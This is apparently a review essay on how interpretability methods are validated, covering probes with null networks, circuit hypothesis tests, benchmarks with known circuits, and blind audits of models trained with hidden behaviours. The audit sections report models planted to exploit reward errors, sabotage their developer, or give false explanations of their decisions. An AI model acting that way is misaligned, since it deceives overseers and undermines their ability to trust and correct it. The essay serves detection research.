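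The fault that interventions most clearly share with the analogy test is restricting which answers are considered. Counting how often the top answer changes and reading what a steered model writes would expose many of the errors this hides. Interventions can also succeed when the model lacks the claimed property, as the analogy test can, though closeness between words is no longer the cause. A steering vector can favour a particular answer letter, a patch can activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and a flexible map can itself carry out the algorithm attributed to the model.

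Interventions are also tested on easy cases. The studies by Zhang and Nanda, Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Sutter and colleagues all use the same task, in which the sentences are short and built from templates and the answer is a single name. A method that works on this task may fail on less regular text, just as steering settings that worked for sycophancy failed for refusal.

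## What would a stronger validation protocol look like?

A stronger protocol would report how far a method's score rises above what the same test gives without the claimed property, and then check whether that margin survives on harder material. Earlier studies supply nearly all the parts. Each of these eight steps deals with a fault that misled researchers about word analogies or newer methods:

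1. Write down the claim before testing it, with the model, layer and kind of input it covers, and name a result that would refute it. This makes it harder to turn a percentage into a broad claim about the inside of a model.
2. Score the method with every possible answer allowed, and print that score beside the restricted one. The gap between them shows how much a rule like the one against input words contributes.
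3. Run the same test without the ingredient that supposedly explains success, as Linzen did by leaving out the offset.
4. Run the whole analysis on matched nulls, such as shuffled pairs, random labels or networks with random weights, and report the margin over them with its uncertainty.
5. Report each category separately, and include hard negatives, which are examples where a likely shortcut leads to the wrong answer.
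6. Test on data that other people wrote for another purpose.
7. Change the model's activations, check that its output changes as predicted, and measure what else changes.
8. Try the method on networks in which researchers have planted the answer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for "this sentence is true" on short factual statements. The probe classifies 950 of 1,000 new statements correctly, and the researcher claims in a draft paper that the model represents truth as a direction. Every number in this example is made up.

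The researcher first makes the claim precise by stating that one direction in layer 20 separates true from false statements, whatever their topic or wording, and that the model uses this direction to answer questions. The claim fails if the probe scores below 70% on any kind of true or false statement, if its margin over random networks is under 10 points, or if removing the direction harms the model's answers no more than removing a random direction does.

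| Step | Invented result | Effect on the 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All answers allowed | 1,050 of 1,500 statements right | Falls to 70% |
| Ablated baseline | Word counts alone score 71% | 24 points remain |
| Matched nulls | 20 random networks average 74%, and the best scores 79% | 21 points remain (interval 18 to 24) |
| Categories | Cities 99%, animals 94%, numbers 80% | Equal weighting gives 91% |
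| Hard negatives | Negated statements 83%, popular misconceptions 56% | The claim fails |
| Data of another origin | News sentences 80%, random networks 62% | 18 points remain |
| Intervention | The model's correct answers fall from 88% to 70%, or to 87% for a random direction | Holds |
| Planted answer | The method reports a direction in 17 of 20 networks that have one and 3 of 20 that don't | Holds, with some false alarms |

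To allow all answers, the researcher adds 500 statements that are neither true nor false, such as "France is hexagonal", and lets the probe answer "neither" when its probability of truth is between 0.2 and 0.8. The probe now gets 900 of the original statements right, because it answers "neither" to 50 that it used to classify correctly. It answers "neither" to only 150 of the new ones. Its overall accuracy is 1,050 out of 1,500, or 70%.

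A probe can reach 74% accuracy on random networks, without anything the model learned. The probe's margin over that baseline is still large. On newspaper sentences, its accuracy drops by 15 points but the margin shrinks only slightly, so reporting only accuracy would make the probe look worse on news than it is.

The strongest evidence against the claim is that the probe calls 44 of 100 widely believed falsehoods true, which refutes the claim as written. The probe may be tracking what people commonly assert, a possibility Levinstein and Herrmann had raised about real truth probes. The intervention doesn't establish the claim, because it shows only that the model uses whatever the direction represents. Removing the direction lowers accuracy at predicting ordinary text by just half a point, so the removal hasn't simply damaged the model.

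The researcher can still publish the narrower result that the probe beats random networks by about 21 points on plain factual statements, and that the model uses the direction the probe found. The claim that this direction represents common belief is new, and testing it requires new misconceptions.

### Comparing an explanation with chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops a statistical version of the comparison with random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for how many they made.

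The proposed test applies the same method to B null networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In the invented example, none of the 20 random networks matches the probe, so p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. If the researcher had tried every layer and reported the best, each random network would need the same search. Otherwise the real model would get more chances to score well than the random networks.

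*Dead Salmons* ran this test with 100 null networks on each of three probing tasks. At every layer of BERT, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, probes did better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. For this task, the null networks kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, compared with about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on the random layers.

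These results also show how a null can be too strict or too weak. A random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" is enough to predict the verdict. A random network is therefore the right null for a claim that BERT computes sentiment, but too strict for a claim that its activations contain sentiment. Guessing is too weak for either claim. *Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotation is a sensible check on claims about single neurons, but it doesn't change what an ordinary linear probe can separate, so it would be useless in the invented example.

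A null cannot show which of several explanations is right when they all fit equally well. *Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple, so researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, but they can test them by setting one unit at a time. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone cannot predict. When no such experiment is available, researchers should report all the explanations that fit.

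### Tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers credit with particular tasks. If a circuit really does all the work, three things should be true:

- The circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- Without the circuit, the rest of the model performs in a way that is unrelated to the full model's performance.
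- Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing a connection that researchers added at random.

Two of the six circuits that Shi and colleagues tested came from Tracr, software that turns a written program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers therefore know the correct circuits for these two, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained networks. One that continues repeated text passed two tests, and one that completes software documentation passed one. The two GPT-2 Small circuits, one for choosing between names and one for comparing years, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little loss.

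The same two circuits met an easier standard by reproducing the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Whether a circuit passes therefore depends on the size of the random circuits researchers compare it with, so a curve showing the results across different sizes is more informative than a single verdict of "pass" or "fail".

A pass on either of the first two tests means only that the data did not reveal a difference, and a small sample makes a pass more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss real differences.

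### Networks with known answers

Tracr networks are useful for checking a method, but they are compiled rather than trained. *InterpBench* (2024) comes closer to ordinary networks with 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. According to the paper, a method that cannot find the circuits in these transformers is unlikely to give faithful results on a large language model. Finding them, however, does not show that the method will work on a large language model.

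Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a network of this kind with ordinary language models. Their benchmark fixes the altered inputs that everyone must use for patching, includes random circuits as a control, and keeps a private test set. For the name task, that set contains names that appear nowhere in the public data. They measure how well a circuit reproduces the model by

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

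where m is the logit difference between two answers and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. They average the distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. For the network with a known circuit, they instead measure how well a method ranks the true connections above the others.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2 on the name task (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
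|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Approximating the patches with gradients | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Linking components with similar vectors | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Patching every connection came closest to reproducing GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples. Whatever the reason, a method that scored well on reproducing a model's behaviour did not necessarily recover a known circuit. The distance score still compares only two answers, so it has the drawbacks of any such measure.

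The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a concept, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search generally did best, while SAE features did no better than neurons. For Gemma-2's answers to easy science questions, distributed alignment search averaged 88% accuracy across layers, compared with 82% for selected neurons and 70% for selected SAE features.

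A shared benchmark helps only if researchers use it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted ten methods. One team improved its circuits by resampling the training data and dropping connections whose effects changed sign. Its method was among the best on most tasks, but it did worse than a simpler method on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, with a distance score of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

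### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. This tests whether investigators can get from a tool's output to a correct conclusion. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward system.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often reported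 faults it didn't have. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, so the gain over ordinary conversation is more informative than the success rate.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for what an investigator could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules about up to four of ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and, with or without help from one tool, predicted the rest.

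| Help for the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The 90% intervals are about two points either way, so SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Without the row for no help, a reader might take 75% as evidence that SAE features reveal the rule. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in this simple setting are unlikely to work in real audits. That is plausible but not certain, because they used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma model. Those SAEs may lack features for a rule the model learned later.

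An audit should also be tested on harmless models to measure how often it raises false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither harmless one. The sabotaging models were easier to catch because they had not been trained to conceal themselves. Two harmless models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a procedure that flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

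### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

The most serious objection to planted tests is that training leaves marks that natural behaviours lack. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that results depend strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how auditable it is, but warns that researchers could optimise those measures without making the model more realistic.

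The clearest evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected answers from ordinary language models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

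Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. The agent did no better with three tools that read activations, including SAEs, than it did by reading the conversation, even though the same kinds of tools had helped in audits of planted behaviours. They explain that a planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

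Their test excluded steering and patching, because an agent that can intervene could nearly run the experiment whose result it is meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that interventions are useless on natural behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on planted behaviours. Researchers trained models to pursue objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert, and found features for each objective. Suppressing those features cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. The behaviour stayed at zero on control prompts, but that doesn't show that the model's other answers were still as good as before.

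Tests with planted behaviours are still worth running because the right answer is known, which is seldom true of natural behaviours. They are more useful for ruling out a method than for confirming that it works. Their results are more trustworthy when they come from several training methods rather than one.

### Is usefulness the better test?

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what it helps people do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks that stand in for real safety problems. It advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting first and to add complexity only when those fail. This is a demanding form of the ablated baseline and would have exposed many weak results early.

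A commenter on the post objects that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, citing Newton and Darwin. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that a proxy task can drift from its goal as researchers optimise for it. Something similar happened to the analogy test, which its creators had offered as a guide to how useful word vectors would be in applications.

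A method can also be useful even if the claim about what it measures is false. Word vectors can improve translation whether or not their offsets are parallel, and a probe that detects obedience can catch lies as long as obedient answers happen to be true. Someone who only needs a working filter may accept that risk, but it is unacceptable for finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers, because there may be no independent way to check the filter's output. *Dead Salmons* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks nulls and estimates of uncertainty.

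### What to expect of every paper

Any researcher who claims to have found a property inside a model can state what would refute the claim, allow all answers, run an ablated baseline, compare the results with nulls and report them by category. For a probe, comparing with 20 null networks means training 20 more small classifiers, without retraining the language model. Hard negatives take more thought, but a researcher can often make the first ones by negating existing sentences.

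Any claim that goes beyond the original dataset should be tested on data from another source, and any claim that the model uses what a method found should be tested with an intervention. Neither test has to be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one behaviour, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, at one or two dollars.

Planting an answer takes the most work, so it is reasonable to expect it of papers that introduce a method, but not of every paper that applies one. *InterpBench*, *AuditBench* and *Pando* have released their models, so others can use them without training their own. Exploratory work can skip most of these steps if it presents its findings as ideas to test.
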